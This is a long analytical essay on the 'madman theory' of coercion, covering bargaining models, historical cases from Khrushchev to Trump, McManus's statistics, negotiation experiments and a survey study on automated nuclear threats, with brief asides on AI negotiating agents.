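The fanatic and the erratic threatener are equally likely to punish a refusal, and that likelihood is well above the critical risk of 0.3. The target obeys only the fanatic, because only then does obedience make much difference to the risk of harm. The largest concession each can extract is (*p* − *q*)*L*, which is 45 for the fanatic, 20 for the calm threatener and 10 for the erratic one. In this example, the erratic agent therefore has half the leverage of the calm one, which everybody expects to back down four times in five. Adding the same amount of random aggression to *p* and *q* would leave an agent's leverage unchanged and make it more dangerous to be near.

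In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Kydd and McManus (2017) use a bargaining model to conclude that threats are widely useful, because there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat can secure a better one. Assurances are necessary only when war would otherwise result, for example because a concession would shift the balance of power. When a state can attack even after getting what it demanded, it can find peaceful coercion harder if war would harm it less, because the target fears weakening itself by conceding.

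In the same illustration, suppose the fanatic demands a border fortress, and that giving it up would raise the target's loss from a later attack from 100 to 500. The remaining 5 per cent risk of attack then adds an expected loss of 25. This brings the total expected loss from complying to 55, while the expected loss from refusing is still 50, so the target refuses even the fanatic.

Strength causes a similar problem. Cebul and colleagues argue that power makes a challenger's threats more credible but its assurances less so, because a strong challenger can easily make another demand. They propose that a state build a reputation for restraint by leaving compliant opponents alone, which they think it can do without weakening its threats. They cite the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz, who complained to UN weapons inspectors after the first Gulf War that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack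 whether or not it met their demands. In the terms used above, he thought *p* and *q* were about the same.

Commercial bargaining has the same structure. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on threats between agents, notes that extortion and bargaining over gains from trade have equivalent payoffs, since in both a deal leaves the two parties better off than the worst case. If a buyer's agent demands a discount and threatens to leave, *p* is the chance that it leaves when the seller refuses, and *q* is the chance that it reopens the price or drops the order even after the seller agrees.

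### Four kinds of apparent madness

McManus uses this reasoning to sort mad leaders into four types. She asks whether others think a leader calculates rationally from extreme preferences or doesn't weigh consequences at all, and whether the madness is limited to certain issues or extends to everything.

A leader with extreme preferences about one issue, such as a historically important province, should do best, because opponents believe the threat and have little fear that giving in will invite another. A leader who is normally sensible but flies into a rage when provoked may also benefit, though less. Opponents still have a reason to avoid provoking such a leader, but some who would give in if war were certain will take the risk when it isn't.

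She expects the other two types to do badly. Opponents of a leader with extreme preferences about everything expect endless demands, and may prefer to fight before that leader gets stronger. A leader with spontaneous mood swings might attack at any time, whatever the opponent does. This last type is the erratic agent in the table and the closest to what people usually mean by unpredictable.

McManus assumes that everybody already knows which type they are facing. Economists have spent more effort on the case where they do not.

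### Imitating the obstinate

David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed in 1982 that a tiny chance of facing an irrational opponent can change how rational players behave. They modelled a chain store with branches in many towns. A competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war. A price war costs the chain more than sharing does, but less than the chain gains from having a town to itself.

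Suppose a chain operates in 20 towns, and a competitor loses as much from a price war as it gains from sharing the market. The competitor then stays out only if the chance of a price war is at least one half. In the last town, a rational chain shares the market because it has no further competitors to scare off. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would scare nobody. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so competitors enter all 20.

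The reasoning changes if competitors think there is one chance in a thousand that the chain's owner is obstinate and fights every entrant regardless of cost.

1. In the last town, the chain needs a reputation of one half to deter entry, meaning that the competitor thinks it at least 50 per cent likely that the owner is obstinate.
2. With two towns left, a rational chain has a reason to fight too, because a chain that fights looks more obstinate. It fights just often enough to raise its reputation to one half for the last town. If its reputation was one quarter to begin with, the total chance of a price war is then one half, which is enough to keep the competitor out.
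3. Each additional town halves the reputation required. With ten towns left it is 1 in 1,024, which is less than one in a thousand.

So a possibility that everyone thinks is remote deters entry into the first 11 towns, and the chain gains a great deal without ever having to fight there.

But the obstinate owner is the most predictable player. Competitors know exactly what such an owner would do, and are unsure only whether they are facing one. To get the same benefit, a rational chain has to fight every entrant, because sharing even one market would reveal that it is rational. A chain that fought at random would lose its reputation the first time it didn't fight.

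The result also depends on competitors seeing what happened in earlier towns. An AI agent that handles thousands of negotiations should have reason to be obstinate, because a reputation for toughness would help it in later ones. But if each supplier sees only its own talks, the agent cannot build that reputation by being tough with other suppliers.

Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul extended this approach in 2000 to bargaining in which both sides may be obstinate. Suppose two people are dividing $100, which loses 1 per cent of its value for each day of delay. Each might be a type that demands $60 and never accepts less, and each, if rational, pretends to be that type. Either can concede at any time and take $40. Waiting another day costs 40 cents and gains $20 if the other side gives in, so it breaks even when the other side has a 2 per cent chance of conceding each day.

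If both sides are equally likely to be obstinate, each concedes at that rate, and the dispute lasts about 25 days on average. Because both pretend to be obstinate, each side's expected payoff is only $40 in today's money, when they could have had $50 each by splitting the money at once.

One side gains an advantage when their reputations differ. Suppose A has a 10 per cent chance of being obstinate and B has a 1 per cent chance. While neither concedes, both reputations grow by about 2 per cent a day, so A would look certain to be obstinate after 115 days and B only after 230. B gains nothing by holding out once A looks certain never to give in. In equilibrium, B concedes immediately with 90 per cent probability. If it does not, its reputation jumps to 10 per cent and the two continue as equals. A expects $58 and B expects $40, so a slightly better reputation for stubbornness is worth almost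 the whole difference between winning and losing.

*War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) adds a "crazy" player to a model of war, one who makes unreasonable offers and always takes the most aggressive option available. McManus reports its finding that a rational leader can sometimes expect a better bargain by pretending to be this player. She counts the result in favour of the madman theory, but warns that it depends on a narrow definition of madness and on particular assumptions about how the bargaining proceeds. The definition matters here because a player who always takes the most aggressive option is predictable.

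### Hidden information and failed bargains

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that each prefers to fighting. One of his answers was private information. States know more than their rivals about their own strength and willingness to fight, and they have an incentive to exaggerate both.

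A small example shows how this leads to war. A and B dispute territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. Whoever won, A would lose 10 from the fighting and B would lose either 10 or 30, but only B knows which. Fighting is therefore worth 40 to a tough B and 20 to a weak one. A makes a single offer, and they fight if B rejects it.

If A knew what war was worth to B, it would offer exactly that, and there would be no war. Because A doesn't know, it must choose between two offers. It can offer 40, which either type of B would accept, and keep 60. Or it can offer 20, which leaves it with 80 if B is weak but leads to a war worth 40 to A if B is tough. If A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B is weak, the low offer brings it 68 on average, so it makes that offer, and war follows in 30 per cent of cases. B cannot prevent this by announcing that it is tough,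 because a weak B would make the same announcement.

In this example, opacity helps only weak agents, and only while strong ones have no good way to prove their strength. If A thinks B is probably tough, it plays safe and offers 40, which gives a weak B twice what it would get if A could see its costs. A tough B gets 40 in every case, so it gains nothing by hiding its costs. If B could prove its costs, for instance by letting A read its code, a tough B would do so for even a small share of the savings from peace. A could then infer that any B that refused was weak.

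Even if each side knew everything about the other's present position, they might still fight. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) analyses conflicts that arise because a side cannot commit to how it will act later. If power is about to shift quickly and substantially, the declining side may fight now because it cannot trust the rising side to keep to today's bargain. The same can happen when the thing in dispute, like the border fortress, would itself change who is stronger.

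### Predictability against ambiguity

The economist Sandeep Baliga argues for predictability in Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* (2017). He compares a state that wants to influence another with an employer who wants a salesman to work harder. The salesman has a reason to do so if his pay depends on his sales, but not if it is random. Likewise, if a leader may do something crazy whatever other states do, they may as well do as they like. To be useful, a madman would have to punish defiance and reward compliance reliably, and Baliga says he would then be "no longer mad".

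His argument states the (*p* − *q*)*L* condition in words, and it seems right about agents that are erratic towards everybody. As he acknowledges, it applies less strongly to ordinary commerce, because courts can make an employer pay. An erratic buyer bound by an enforceable contract is less of a worry than an erratic state.

The best case for ambiguity involves a narrower kind of uncertainty, about where a line lies. Suppose a challenger can take up to 100 units of something, and the defender will respond with a punishment in which the challenger loses 150 units if it goes past a limit. If the challenger knows that the limit is 50, it takes 50. If it knows only that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, each further unit it takes gains it 1 but adds one percentage point to the risk of punishment, an expected loss of 1.5. It does best to take nothing. The defender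 therefore gains by hiding its limit, and announcing a limit of zero would not help if nobody believed that it would fight over a single unit. But the defender in this example is unpredictable only about its limit. It always punishes a challenger that crosses the limit, and the challenger has to be sure that it is safe if it takes nothing.

A related paper by Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), models a small power that refuses weapons inspections, so that a larger one cannot tell whether it is armed. The doubt can substitute for weapons, which reduces the small power's incentive to build them. This too is concealment, and the small power can benefit from it without behaving oddly.

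Chance can also make an enormous threat usable. Nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a minor demand, but a threatener can take steps that carry a small risk of one. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Ellsberg thought that the shooting down of an American U-2 spy plane added this element of chance on the last Saturday of the Cuban Missile Crisis. As with the airport patrols, the threat can work even if the target knows the odds, as long as nobody knows the outcome in advance. The target also has to believe that giving in will stop the process.

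However, the threatener runs the same risk as the target, and does so in every dispute. If each dispute carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the threatener has an even chance of disaster within 69 disputes, and a program that negotiates constantly could get through that many in an afternoon.

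## The historical record of madman diplomacy

The critical-risk formula assumes that a target can judge how likely the threatener is to act. Leaders who tried to look mad often failed before the target could make that judgment, because it missed or misread the signal. Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, sort such failures into three problems. A target may not understand the threatener's message, may understand the threat but not believe it, or may believe it and still refuse because it expects more demands if it gives in. In the earlier condition, (*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*, the first two problems keep *p* low and the third raises *q*.

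### Khrushchev and Berlin

West Berlin lay deep inside communist East Germany, and American, British and French troops had the right of access to it. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the three powers six months to agree to a peace treaty with East Germany and let West Berlin become a "free city". He threatened to end their access if they refused, and he also threatened war. He tried to look dangerous, and at one dinner with Americans he made drunken threats of nuclear attack. He also moved medium-range missiles to bases near Berlin, but American intelligence largely missed them until much later.

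Some Western officials took the performance seriously. McManus quotes the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, who called Khrushchev "a madman like Hitler capable of anything". John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had said in 1956 that Khrushchev was the first top Soviet leader who might well act without calculating the consequences. Officials feared that he would lash out if somebody defied him, but few thought that he wanted a war. The British ambassador in Moscow called him "a normal human being, with a normal family life", and noted that he had lost a son in the Second World War.

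That fear moved the British, who were ready to recognise East Germany and negotiate new terms of access. President Eisenhower thought that backing down would badly damage America's position in the world, so he accepted some risk of war. Part of the difference was in critical risk, since conceding would have hurt the Americans more. They also came to believe the threat less. By the summer of 1959 a State Department report had called Khrushchev's mood swings strategic, and Vice-President Richard Nixon had come back from Moscow convinced that they were an act. In September Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum, having obtained a summit with Eisenhower but no change in Berlin.

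Khrushchev tried again with John F. Kennedy in 1961, threatening to wipe out West Germany and ordering a test of the largest nuclear bomb ever built. By the time the test took place in late October, he had given up his demand and walled off West Berlin instead.

### Nixon's nuclear alert

Nixon had seen through Khrushchev's act, but ten years later he tried one himself. In 1968 he told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted North Vietnam to believe he "might do anything to stop the war", though he later denied the conversation. In October 1969, as president, he put part of America's nuclear force on alert. He hoped to alarm Soviet leaders into pushing their North Vietnamese allies to negotiate.

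He also wanted to hide the alert from the American public and from allied governments, who would have objected. Officials therefore picked forces whose movements the public was unlikely to notice, whether or not those forces had anything to do with Vietnam. The Pentagon told commanders to make their measures "discernible" to Moscow but not threatening, and kept the alert's purpose from even the most senior of them.

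Soviet officials noticed that American forces were changing their alert status around the world, but interviews years later revealed that the Kremlin had no idea why. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, mention some evidence that Moscow thought the Americans were warning it about an unrelated border conflict with China. North Vietnam conceded nothing. The alert also forced American commanders to relax some peacetime safety rules, and they nearly had an accident with a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons.

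The Soviet reading may have been partly right. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger later said they had wanted to discourage a Soviet attack on China. No attack came, so if that was the main purpose, the alert may have worked. But during the alert Kissinger told Haldeman that it was meant to jar both the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. Historians with access to the American records still disagree about its purpose, so Soviet officers watching from outside had little chance of working it out in two weeks.

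A clearer signal might not have helped much either. The Soviets had known Nixon for two decades as a calculating politician, and one of their officials said he "used to exaggerate his intentions regularly".

### The two Koreas in 2017 and 2018

In his first year as president, Donald Trump demanded that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, threatened it with "fire and fury" and told the United Nations that he might "totally destroy" the country. His own officials undercut these threats. The secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, said there was no imminent threat of war, and the defence secretary, James Mattis, said in Seoul that war was not America's goal. Trump then changed course and met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, three times in 2018 and 2019.

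Kim paused tests of nuclear weapons and long-range missiles for a while, but he kept his arsenal and continued to expand it. Seitz and Talmadge think the pause may have had little to do with the threats, since North Korea may not have needed more tests at the time. They also suspect that Kim feared further demands if he disarmed, though they admit this is impossible to prove. The case is weak evidence against madman tactics because a calm threat would probably have failed too. Kim's government regards the arsenal as essential to its survival, so its critical risk was extremely high.

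Trump used the same approach on an ally. In 2017, when his administration wanted to renegotiate its free-trade agreement with South Korea, he told his chief negotiator to warn the Koreans that "this crazy guy will pull out of the deal". Drezner recounts both Korean cases in *Does the Madman Theory Actually Work?* and notes that South Korea agreed to changes, though minor ones. Trump asked for little, and South Korea could comply without giving up much. A sane president might also leave a trade agreement, so it is hard to say how much the pretence of madness added.

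Misunderstood signals are the best documented of the three problems, because Soviet officials themselves described their confusion in 1969. Disbelief is nearly as well documented for Berlin, where Western officials wrote down their doubts at the time. The fear of further demands is harder to document, since governments that refuse to concede seldom explain why.

### The madman who seemed predictable

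The most successful coercion in this literature is Adolf Hitler's seizure of the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, in 1938. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, privately called Hitler "half mad", but after meeting him told the cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". In McManus's account, British officials thought Hitler cared so much about the Sudetenland that he would certainly fight for it. They also believed, or at least hoped, that he wanted only to unite the Germans, and Hitler encouraged this by telling Chamberlain that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe. They gave way because they thought war was nearly certain if they refused and that agreeing offered a good chance of peace.

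The assurance was false, and it worked only once. Hitler occupied Prague the following March, and Britain went to war when he attacked Poland that September.

McManus compares this case with those of two leaders whom American officials thought mad on every issue. The Reagan administration bombed Muammar Gaddafi's Libya in 1986, and the George W. Bush administration invaded Saddam Hussein's Iraq in 2003. British intelligence analysts, however, had judged Saddam to be rational and calculating, but with an insatiable appetite for power. The United States had the power to fight both men, as McManus acknowledges, so neither case shows what a weaker country would have done.

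Drezner describes her distinction as one between extreme preferences and extreme tactics. However, her second category is leaders who do not weigh consequences. That is different from extreme tactics, which a leader with extreme preferences may choose rationally, as Hitler did in 1938.

### Madness reputations in the statistics

Historians write about famous cases, so their work cannot show how often a reputation for madness helps. In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2020) measured how often news reports from 1986 to 2010 called each leader "crazy", "insane", "irrational" or similar, and used each year's score to predict conflict in the next. Leaders in the top 15 per cent of scores above zero count as having a strong madness reputation, and the others above zero as having a slight one. A slight reputation can be very slight, and Tony Blair had one for nine years. The highest score belongs to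 Abdalá Bucaram, a president of Ecuador nicknamed "El Loco". The figures below come from the corrected tables that McManus published after finding a mistake in her measure of military capabilities.

She first tests whether a reputation for madness deters challengers. Each of the 62,384 observations pairs a possible challenger with a possible target for up to a year. In 0.7 per cent of them, the challenger started a militarised dispute, meaning it threatened, displayed or used force.

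Other states challenged leaders with strong reputations for madness far more often than leaders with none. In McManus's probit model, a strong reputation (coefficient 0.90) raises the target's risk of being challenged from 0.7 per cent to about 6 per cent. For a more hostile pair of states, it raises the risk from 5 per cent to about 23 per cent. Leaders with slight reputations were about 1.4 times as likely to be challenged as leaders with none.

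Her second test measures how often targets responded with military action of their own in 759 disputes that had already begun. They did so 42 per cent of the time. If a typical dispute has that chance of resistance, a challenger's strong reputation for madness raises it to about 59 per cent. This is the closest the data come to a direct test of madness as bargaining leverage, and the result is the opposite of what Nixon hoped.

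This effect is also fragile. Only about 15 of the disputes had a challenger with a strong reputation. The effect disappears when McManus averages each leader's reputation over five or ten years, and it loses statistical significance when she ignores words inside quotations. The result on deterrence holds under all of these checks.

McManus also let the effect vary with the challenger's share of the two sides' combined military capabilities. The table applies her coefficients to a dispute in which the target would have a 42 per cent chance of resisting a challenger with no reputation for madness.

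| Challenger's madness reputation | Resistance if challenger holds 20% of capabilities | Resistance if challenger holds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 42% |
| Slight | 15% | 39% |
| Strong | 38% | 68% |

A slight reputation for madness seems to help a weak challenger a great deal, although the benefit is statistically clear only when the challenger holds less than about 40 per cent of the two sides' combined capabilities. McManus attributes the pattern to the problem of assurance, which grows with a challenger's power.

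However, a reputation for madness also harms weak leaders when they are the targets, and a leader cannot easily look mad only when making demands. McManus's coefficients imply that, against a challenger with 80 per cent of the capabilities, even a slight reputation for madness raises the yearly risk of a dispute from 0.7 to about 1.9 per cent.

Neighbours can also sign a pact instead of fighting or giving in. Over the same years, leaders with strong reputations for madness were more likely than others to enter nonaggression pacts, but those with slight reputations were not. The effect was weaker for distant states and for those with many allies, which had less need of a promise. Saudi Arabia signed a nonaggression pact with Saddam in 1989. He invaded Kuwait the next year, and the Saudis joined the coalition against him. A leader who has frightened the neighbours may have to give formal assurances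 that a calmer leader would not need to give, and the neighbours may be wrong to rely on them.

### Tariffs and Iran

In April 2025, shortly after Trump announced tariffs on most of America's trading partners, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, used a term from game theory for the approach, "strategic uncertainty", which he said meant not telling the other side where you will end up. Over the following months Trump paused tariffs, reimposed them and changed their level.

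Canada's experience shows how unpredictability can work against the leader who uses it. According to Seitz and Talmadge, Trump justified his measures at different times by Canada's low defence spending, its record on fentanyl smuggling and its trade practices, so Canadian officials could not tell which concession would satisfy him. They also had reason to doubt that any would, because he was reopening a trade agreement that Canada had already renegotiated at his insistence in his first term. In October he raised tariffs again because Ontario had paid for advertisements in favour of free trade.

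Trump's threats lost credibility as well. He withdrew his most extreme tariffs after markets fell in April, and some people on Wall Street began to use the label TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out". Observers had found a pattern in behaviour that seemed erratic, and they could use it to forecast his actions and discount his largest threats.

Defenders of the strategy still have a serious case. Britain made concessions, and in July 2025 the European Union accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its exports. Uncertainty harms an exporting country because its firms cannot plan, so the country may make concessions just to end it. A steady tariff would not create that pressure. Defenders can also point to South Korea in 2018, where Trump got something without carrying out his threat. The historian Niall Ferguson makes a larger claim about deterrence. He thinks that hostile governments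 were wary of Trump in his first term because he seemed wild, and that Vladimir Putin would not have invaded Ukraine if Trump had still been president. Drezner reports and disputes this claim in *It's a Mad Mad Mad Madman's World*. The historian James Boys is more guarded. According to the summary of his book in the Center for the National Interest's *US Grand Strategy and the Madman Theory* (2026), he argues that calculated irrationality can terrify adversaries into submission, but at enormous risk.

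Some of what defenders of madman diplomacy praise is ordinary secrecy. In 2016, for example, Trump complained that the United States announced its troop movements to the Islamic State in advance. Hiding a military move from an enemy is close to matching pennies, a game in which a player whose move is predicted loses, and neither side of this debate needs to object to it. It has little to do with leaving Canada unsure what the United States wants it to concede.

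Seitz and Talmadge attribute the concessions that Trump did win to America's economic strength. Judging by who conceded, that seems largely right to me, but the record is not enough to settle it.

Britain settled, while China held out until Trump himself called the level of tariffs unsustainable. Differences in economic power can explain this, but Trump's unpredictability cannot, because every trading partner faced it. Unpredictability may still have added a little to the pressure on each of them. Measuring that effect would require knowing what a consistent president would have got with the same tariffs.

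McManus's statistics support Trump's defenders less than they may appear to. Drezner, a sceptic, suggests that Trump's reputation for madness can fairly be called slight, and that a slight reputation may help in a crisis. But the corrected results link that benefit to military weakness, and the United States is stronger than almost every country it threatens.

An essay in Fortune (2026) adds that Nixon's pose depended on conditions that no longer exist. Soviet leaders were cautious and worked in a rigid hierarchy, and the American government normally looked controlled, so apparent madness stood out. Today people share, leak and mock a threat within minutes, and when a president makes one every week, they have little reason to treat the next as special.

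Iran is the hardest recent case to interpret. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, although Iran was certified as complying, and imposed severe sanctions. He called off an air strike at the last minute in June 2019, then had the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani killed in January 2020. Iran did not agree to a broader deal. It gradually abandoned its nuclear commitments, and Seitz and Talmadge wrote in 2020 that Iran had little reason to trust any new agreement with Trump.

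On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. A coercive threat succeeds when nobody has to carry it out, so the war is evidence against the years of pressure that preceded it. It is weaker evidence about unpredictability in particular, because Iran's leaders may have found the demands too costly or expected an attack whatever they did, and outsiders cannot yet read the records that would show which. Drezner had warned before Trump's second term that a president who fails to convince others of his madness can prove it only by acting on his most outlandish threats. Doing so may make the next threat easier to believe, but it does not reassure a government considering giving in.

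### What the record cannot settle

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of leaders. Saddam Hussein is one of the two leaders in 12 of the 20 observations that most influence McManus's deterrence result, and the case studies repeatedly cover the same few men.

Leaders also choose when to act mad. Nixon tried it when he was desperate to end a war he could not win by ordinary means, and a tactic saved for hopeless situations will have a poor record even if it helps a little. The 759 disputes also leave out any case in which a leader's reputation frightened a rival into conceding before anyone made a military threat. When McManus adjusted her model for how disputes arise, strong reputations still went with more resistance, but such adjustments depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

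Conflict may also cause a reputation for madness. Newspapers are more likely to call a leader crazy after he has invaded a neighbour, and such a leader will have enemies anyway. McManus partly addresses this problem by using the previous year's reputation and controlling for recent disputes. When she looks only at pairs of states that had a dispute in the previous 15 years, the coefficient for targets with strong reputations falls from 0.90 to 0.52. Old hostility probably explains part of the association, though a substantial effect remains. Survey experiments can avoid the problem by assigning a fictional leader's reputation at random.

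### From heads of government to software

Misunderstood signals should be at least as big a problem for software agents. A supplier who receives a wild message from a purchasing agent may well conclude that the program is broken. The supplier can also call the firm that owns the agent, much as foreign governments listened to Mattis and Tillerson.

AI agents and political leaders acquire reputations differently. Khrushchev's opponents had to judge him from a few meetings and some intelligence reports. If a firm's agent runs on a model that anyone can rent, a rival can hold thousands of practice negotiations with a similar agent and learn whether its threats are empty. Traders took weeks to conclude that "Trump Always Chickens Out" (TACO), but a program could find such a pattern in an afternoon. However, a firm can replace or retrain its agent overnight, which a government cannot do with a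 head of state, so what rivals have learned may quickly go out of date.

An AI purchasing agent has much less at stake than a state in a nuclear crisis. If it walks away from a deal, it usually loses only that deal, so a seller can believe its threat to leave without thinking it irrational. The nearest diplomatic parallel is the South Korean trade talks, where the threat was plausible, the demand modest and the gain small.

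## Experiments with human negotiators and survey respondents

Psychologists can randomly assign a temper to a negotiator, but not to a head of government. Random assignment avoids a problem in the historical record, where leaders tend to act mad when their other options have run out. *The advantages of being unpredictable* (Sinaceur, Adam and colleagues, 2013) reports three such experiments, which are the strongest direct evidence that unpredictability extracts concessions.

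### Mood swings at the bargaining table

Earlier research had found that anger often works in negotiation. Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) summarise the usual explanation, which is that people assume an angry counterpart is tough and has strict limits. Sinaceur and colleagues asked whether a negotiator whose mood keeps changing does better than one who stays angry.

In the first experiment, business students negotiated a joint venture face to face. One student in each pair expressed either steady anger or alternating anger and happiness. Their partners conceded more when the emotions alternated. According to Rice Business's *Unpredictable Negotiating Behavior Predictably Leads To More Concessions*, the student expressing these emotions followed a script and made the same proposals on matters such as profit sharing in both versions, so the offers cannot explain the difference.

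In the second experiment, undergraduates used a computer to sell mobile phones to a buyer they believed was real but whose messages the experimenters controlled. Over five rounds of offers on three issues, the messages were always happy, always angry or alternated between the two. The Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* reports that sellers conceded more to the angry buyer than to the happy one, and most to the buyer who alternated. This is the most convincing of the three designs because it tests anger and alternation separately. If only the amount of anger mattered, a buyer who was angry half the time should have done worse than one who was angry throughout.

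In the third experiment, participants read a scenario about a negotiator who was either steadily angry or swung between anger and disappointment. They again conceded more to the inconsistent negotiator. But the experiment didn't include a negotiator who was only disappointed, and Lelieveld, van Dijk and colleagues (2013) argue in *Does communicating disappointment in negotiations help or hurt?* that disappointment alone can draw generous offers. Disappointment, rather than inconsistency, may therefore explain some of the result.

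In the second experiment, buyers with mood swings won more than buyers who were always angry or always happy. None of the experiments compared mood swings with a calm, neutral manner, so they do not show whether a buyer with mood swings would win more than one who expresses no emotion.

The unpredictability in these experiments was also quite narrow. In the first experiment, the negotiator's mood varied while the offers followed a script. Even the moods followed a simple rule, so a seller who noticed it could have guessed the tone of the next message. Marwan Sinaceur said in INSEAD Knowledge's *Madness and the Delicate Art of Exercising Power in Negotiating* that starting happy and then turning angry worked better than the reverse. Unpredictability alone does not easily explain why the order should matter so much.

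### The feeling of lost control

In all three experiments, people who faced an inconsistent negotiator felt less control over the outcome, and this feeling statistically accounted for their larger concessions. Psychologists call this mediation. Suppose that mood swings lower people's sense of control by one point on a seven-point scale, and that each lost point goes with $4 of extra concessions. The feeling then accounts for $4 of the effect. If mood swings raise concessions by $5 in total, only $1 is left for other explanations. (These figures are hypothetical.)

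The evidence that a feeling of lost control led to the concessions is weaker than the evidence for the main result. The researchers assigned the moods at random, but they could not assign the feeling, so something else, such as confusion, might have caused both the feeling and the concessions. The explanation is more plausible because the same pattern appeared in three different set-ups.

Sinaceur's explanation is that people dislike uncertainty and concede to end it by securing a deal. In the theory of critical risk, by contrast, a target concedes because it thinks punishment is likely enough to make resisting worse than conceding. A negotiator who feels out of control may concede for relief, even if the risk of losing the deal has not changed. Both explanations can be true, but conceding brings relief only if the target expects the uncertainty to stop afterwards.

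The other side also has to believe the emotion. The Program on Negotiation describes an experiment by Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and Gerben Van Kleef in which students playing the seller of a used car watched a video of a buyer making an offer. The actor playing the buyer was neutral, made himself angry by recalling something that had really angered him, or put on an angry face while feeling nothing. Compared with the neutral buyer, sellers demanded less from the genuinely angry one and more from the one faking anger, whom they distrusted.

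The scripted students in the first of Sinaceur's experiments were also faking emotion, so faking it does not always fail. But a negotiator who fakes emotion badly can end up worse off than one who shows none.

### Voters and mad leaders

In *Madman or Mad Genius*, Schwartz (2023) used five survey experiments to study perceived madness in international politics. He found that it gives a leader "limited advantages" in bargaining with foreign adversaries, which he considers clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier research had found. But he also found significant disadvantages at home, which can weaken the leader's advantage abroad.

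Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* explains how this happens. Voters want a competent leader, so they disapprove of one who seems crazy. Foreign governments see this disapproval and doubt that the leader can sustain a costly threat. The article applies this argument to the tariffs of April 2025, which Trump paused before he had made any deals. In May, the United States cut its tariffs on China from 145 to 30 per cent without getting any specific, substantive concession.

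Voters also punish leaders for threatening something and then backing down, a loss that political scientists call an audience cost. *Is There a Trump Effect*, an experiment run during the 2016 presidential transition, found that Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down. Audience costs can strengthen a threat, because a leader who would suffer for retreating has a reason to carry it out. Disapproval of the threatened policy itself weakens the threat, because it gives the leader a reason to retreat. An erratic leader risks incurring both disapproval and audience costs, and incurs audience costs again each time he changes his mind.

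McManus has also used survey experiments. In the abstract of a talk based mainly on these experiments and a survey, she says that perceived madness makes threats more credible but makes it harder to commit credibly to peace, especially when the reputation for madness is very strong. In the notation used earlier, perceived madness raises both *p*, the chance of punishment after a refusal, and *q*, the chance of punishment after compliance.

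### Handing the threat to a machine

A leader who wants a threat to be believed could also let a computer carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people respond to such threats in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, he keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

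The researchers ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and on 117 Members of Parliament. The table compares responses to the automated threat with those to the ordinary one.

| | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO crosses the line | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
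| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of a launch by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first sample, the share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent, but between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it, depending on the version. The first survey had stressed that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. When the researchers dropped that wording from the second survey, the automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

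This leverage comes from a visible commitment. Putin announces a rule, foreign intelligence confirms that it is in force, and the machine follows it whatever the cost to Russia. The machine resembles the program that always goes straight in Chicken, which wins because its opponent can predict it. If the machine launched at random, holding back would not protect NATO, so the threat would give NATO no reason to do so. The experiment therefore supports removing a leader's discretion, whereas madman tactics depend on others fearing how the leader will use it.

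But the respondents did not reason quite as the theory of threats predicts. Under the earlier condition, (*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*, a threat gains force only if it widens the gap between *p* and *q*. In the first sample, automation raised the estimate of *p* by about 12 points and the estimate of *q*, here the chance of a mistaken launch even if NATO holds back, by about 13. The gap did not widen, so Russia's threat should have gained no force, yet more people wanted to back down.

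Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the fear of accidents may itself push people to give in. Giving in for that reason makes sense if people assume that Russia will switch the system off once the crisis ends, but Putin does not promise this in his threat.

The MPs' answers raise the same difficulty. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a computer would decide, but were less willing to cross the line when the computer would decide. The researchers offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the computer, partly because nobody can reason with it as they might with a person, and so preferred the safer course. This seems similar to the loss of control that Sinaceur's participants reported. Alternatively, an MP who backed down may have found it easier to justify the decision to voters by pointing to an unprecedented computer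 system. Each MP also saw both versions, which may have encouraged some to give different answers.

### Why the experiments look kinder than the record

Leaders with strong reputations for madness met more resistance in McManus's statistical study, and Nixon and Khrushchev gained little by acting mad. The experiments give more favourable results, partly because they remove several obstacles that these leaders faced.

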